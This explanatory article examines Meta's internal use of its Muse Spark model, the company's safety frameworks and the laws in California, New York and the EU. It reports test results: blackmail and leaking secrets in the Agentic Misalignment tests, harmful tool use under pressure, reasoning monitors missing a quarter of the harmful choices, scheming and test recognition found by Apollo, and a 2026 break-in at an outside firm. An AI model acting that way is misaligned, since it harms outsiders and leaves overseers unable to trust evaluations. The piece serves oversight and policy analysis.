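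Keeping a model inside the company greatly reduces some risks, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon first has to get access to the model. Internal use does much less to reduce the risk that the model behaves in ways its developer cannot control. Meta wrote in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, that this kind of failure may be about as likely in internal deployment as in any other. An agent inside an AI company may be able to reach valuable code and computers, and perhaps the systems that monitor it. OpenAI has warned that future models that better understand their own situation could circumvent oversight in internal deployment.

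There is also a good argument for using a model inside the company before releasing it to the public. Staff can find faults before billions of people use it, and real work may reveal behaviour that tests miss. But the company decides how much anyone else learns about what went wrong.

### What is known about the January checks

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes evaluations "at regular intervals" on versions from training and on launch candidates. The version that employees tried in January may have been one of these, but the description of the process gives no dates.

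Before a later trial with a small share of its users, Meta carried out preliminary risk assessments and switched on its chemical and biological safeguards. It may have done the same before the January trial with employees, but no public account seems to give the number of staff involved, the safeguards in place, or whether the model could act on Meta's own systems. Meta has promised to publish relevant incidents and monitoring results from the pre-release use of "future" frontier models.

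The model's risk rating in January is also unknown. By April, Meta had rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because it could not rule out that an unprotected public version would substantially help an attacker. It lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" once safeguards were taken into account. Under the framework in force in January, Meta was supposed to restrict a high-risk model to a core research team. If the January model already had that rating, giving it to ordinary employees without effective safeguards would have been hard to reconcile with the framework.

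That doesn't show that Meta broke the rule, because the January model was less finished, Meta may have added safeguards, and the old framework set a different standard for "high". Outsiders can't check whether Meta followed the rule.

### The two frameworks

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework in February of that year, fulfilling a promise it made in May 2024 when it signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026, one day before releasing Muse Spark, so the old version applied for almost the whole time the model was available only inside the company.

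Both frameworks start from catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent and work back to "threat scenarios", the chains of events that could cause them.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Critical risk | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
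| Response to critical risk | Stop development | Develop only with sufficient safeguards |
| High risk | The model gives significant help towards a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Response to high risk | Do not release; limit access to a core research team | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Internal use | Grouped with Meta's own products as "closed deployment" | A separate type of deployment |

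The newer framework should catch dangerous models that the old one would miss. Under the old definition, a model "uniquely enabled" a scenario only if the scenario would not happen without that model. If a rival's model could give an attacker the same help, Meta's model would not meet the definition. The new test for high risk is whether the model is a material factor, even if it isn't the only one.

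For a dangerous model, Meta's framework has replaced "stop" with "develop with mitigations". This weakens the rule less than it seems to, because the old framework also let Meta resume work once it had adequate safeguards. The limits on access have weakened more clearly. Meta used to promise that only a small number of experts could use a critical-risk model and only a core research team could use a high-risk one. It now promises "heightened access controls", which could mean many things.

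Both frameworks cover internal use, but less thoroughly than public release. In 2025 Meta said it would consider planned internal deployment when assessing risk, and would test the safeguards on models it did not intend to release. The new framework counts internal deployment as deployment, so in principle a high-risk model needs effective safeguards before ordinary employees can use it. But Meta also says that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment.

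Meta will publish a preparedness report when it releases a frontier model, but not when it gives one to staff. It will regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to "relevant authorities" where appropriate. Its rule against deploying a model with unresolved chemical or biological risks refers specifically to external deployment. For cybersecurity, Meta tests the base model when assessing internal use, while for its products it also tries to bring out the model's abilities with extra software and tools. That seems backwards if employees are using the model as an agent, because an agent needs tools to act.

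Meta introduced the framework in a 2026 blog post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, where it said its standards applied to open models, closed models and controlled access for developers. That list did not include internal use.

Under the new framework, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether Meta can deploy a model. The chief AI officer is Wang, who has an interest in releasing his own lab's models. Meta's board oversees compliance, and the company is developing a way for employees to report violations anonymously. Those reports will go to an internal governance team, but also to the same two officials.

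### Testing for loss of control

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. No one can list every disaster that might follow, so Meta looks for the failure of two safeguards it has today: its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it afterwards.

Meta tests a model in two stages. The first checks whether the model has basic abilities that could cause trouble, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or changing its performance when it is being tested. It also checks whether the model can pursue a side task that conflicts with its main task and still do both well. A model that shows any of these abilities goes on to harder tests, such as doing the research of a senior engineer at Meta or getting past a monitoring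 system unnoticed.

Meta also tests how a model tends to behave. Its examples of acceptable results are an honesty score of at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, and a rate of harmful actions of at most 50% on a test called Agentic Misalignment. These limits apply once a model has certain abilities, such as completing the two-hour software tasks.

Muse Spark easily met the honesty standard, with 89.1%. In the Agentic Misalignment test, a model manages email for an imaginary company and learns that the company will replace it or has goals that conflict with its own. The model can protect its position only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail or passing secrets to a competitor. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, just within the limit, with a margin of error of about five points. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions.

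A limit of 50% is very lenient when two rival models scored zero. Meta points out that the scenarios are less realistic because they leave the model no ethical way to keep its goal, and that the Meta AI app did not let Muse Spark act as this kind of agent at the time. That restriction is reassuring about the app but not about internal use, because a company can give its staff an agent long before it sells one.

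Meta rated the overall risk of loss of control as "moderate or lower", mainly because the model lacked the necessary abilities. For example, it struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing noticeably worse at its main task. This is a reasonable basis for the rating, but it will weaken as models improve.

PropensityBench, another test, gives a model both safe and dangerous tools and puts it under pressure, for instance by shortening a deadline. Muse Spark chose a harmful action in 24.5% of cases. The most recent models Meta could cite for comparison were GPT-5.2, at 34.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 52.9%, but OpenAI and Google both had newer models by then. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* nevertheless presented Muse Spark's tendency as lower than that of current leading models. Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, ran the test.

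In the same test, monitoring the model's written reasoning missed a quarter of its misaligned behaviour, because the model often chose a harmful tool without mentioning anything suspicious. A company that lets agents work unattended therefore needs to monitor their actions as well as their reasoning.

### A model that recognised its tests

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. It tested a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch for behaviours including sabotage, attempts to escape oversight and deliberate underperformance. In a summary dated 26 May 2026, under *A Science of Scheming* on its website, it reported that the model had "the highest rate of evaluation awareness we have observed to date".

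Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Meta, Muse Spark often identified Apollo's scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. It sometimes named Apollo.

This weakens the test results, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can score well and still misbehave in ordinary use. Apollo's tests did find that Muse Spark sometimes schemed, at limited rates in realistic situations and much more often when it had a strong incentive.

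Meta searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested. It found them in an average of 17.6% of cases on public tests, compared with 1.0% on Meta's unpublished tests. The report's summary gives different figures, 19.8% and 2.0%. The model may have read about the public tests during training, or Meta's scenarios may have looked more realistic.

Meta then compared the model's behaviour when it was suspicious with its behaviour when it was not. The difference was statistically significant in three of 20 alignment tests, and in all three the model did better when suspicious. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it should, the success rate was about 82% in suspicious cases and 57% in the rest.

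That gap has only a small effect on the overall score, because the model's output expressed suspicion in just 8.5% of cases on that test. If suspicion caused the whole 25-point gap, it raised the score by about two percentage points (0.085 × 25). The true effect could be smaller, since the model may be more likely to recognize a test when the right answer is also more obvious.

The effect could also be larger. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, and Meta would have counted those cases as showing no suspicion. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness. Several of Meta's comparisons also had very little data. On the test of sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), the model voiced suspicion in only three of 1,319 cases, so Meta could hardly have detected an effect.

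Meta called for more research but concluded that the finding was "not a blocking concern for release", because none of the three affected tests concerned dangerous abilities or had influenced the decision to launch. On Meta's internal tests of dangerous abilities, the model almost never voiced suspicion, and Meta did not find enough evidence that it was deliberately underperforming. This is a fair defence of the chemical and biological results, but it is less convincing for judgements about how the model tends to behave, which depend on the kind of test that Apollo ran.

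OpenAI has the same problem. It found that this sort of reasoning increased in o3 and later models during reinforcement learning meant to improve their abilities. Evidence from employees' real use could help, because ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Meta promises in its new framework to include evidence from internal deployment in its preparedness reports, which should make them more informative if the company describes its findings in detail.

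### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, the month Meta's lab delivered its models. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train "frontier models", which the law defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The total includes later training such as reinforcement learning.

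Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", a phrase the law does not define. It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The company must send summaries of its assessments of these internal-use risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public cannot see these summaries.

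The law does not require a company to get permission, hire an outside tester or publish test results before employees start using a model. It requires a public report only when the company makes the model available to others. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

The January model may not have been covered at all. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter that the model uses at a time. Muse Spark Open, the later version whose size Meta disclosed, uses 42 billion parameters. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft did with a model of similar active size, pretraining took

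6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a thirteenth of California's threshold, so reinforcement learning would have had to use about 12 times as much computing power as pretraining to reach it. This estimate is rough, since the January model may have differed in size and training data. But it fits Meta's explanation that it treated Muse Spark as a frontier model under its own framework because the model would probably exceed Meta's earlier ones in risky abilities. The framework also allows computing power as a reason, but Meta did not cite it.

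If the model did exceed the threshold, Meta's 2025 framework was a poor match for the law because it had no section on loss of control, though Meta could have met that requirement in a separate document. The April framework fits much better because it includes reports to the authorities on internal use and has the same computing threshold as California's.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover this model's internal use at Meta. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California gives developers 15 days to report in most cases. Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation.

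### Europe and the White House

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. By the estimate above, Muse Spark could plausibly have reached the EU threshold once Meta added post-training.

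But these duties apply only if the company puts the model on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before then, and one of its introductory recitals excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A company planning a European release may still have to notify the European Commission before the release, because notice is due within two weeks of the company knowing that a model will pass the threshold.

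The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to follow the law and show in some other way that it complies. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026.

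The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 Meta joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Meta and five other companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The auditors could give outsiders their first independent information about internal deployment, but only if the standards require them to examine it and let them report what they find.

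### The August 2026 incident

In August 2026 Meta confirmed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed similar break-ins by their own models.

Irregular said the incident did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. A sandbox is a closed environment for testing software, and the model apparently did not have to break out of one because the connection was already open. That makes the incident less alarming as a sign of the model's skill, but no more acceptable to the company it attacked, which had nothing to do with the test. Meta had already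 released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, but the incident shows how testing within the industry can harm outsiders.

Two days after the disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Zuckerberg that such incidents showed the risks of deploying pre-release models internally, particularly with reduced safeguards. Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. She asked how safety controls on Meta's internal models differed from those on public versions, who could approve a test with weaker safeguards, and whether anyone had monitored this test in real time.

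She also asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency. Even California's law probably didn't require a report of this incident. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that clearly increase catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and involves no such deception generally wouldn't qualify, even if the model is large enough for the law to apply.
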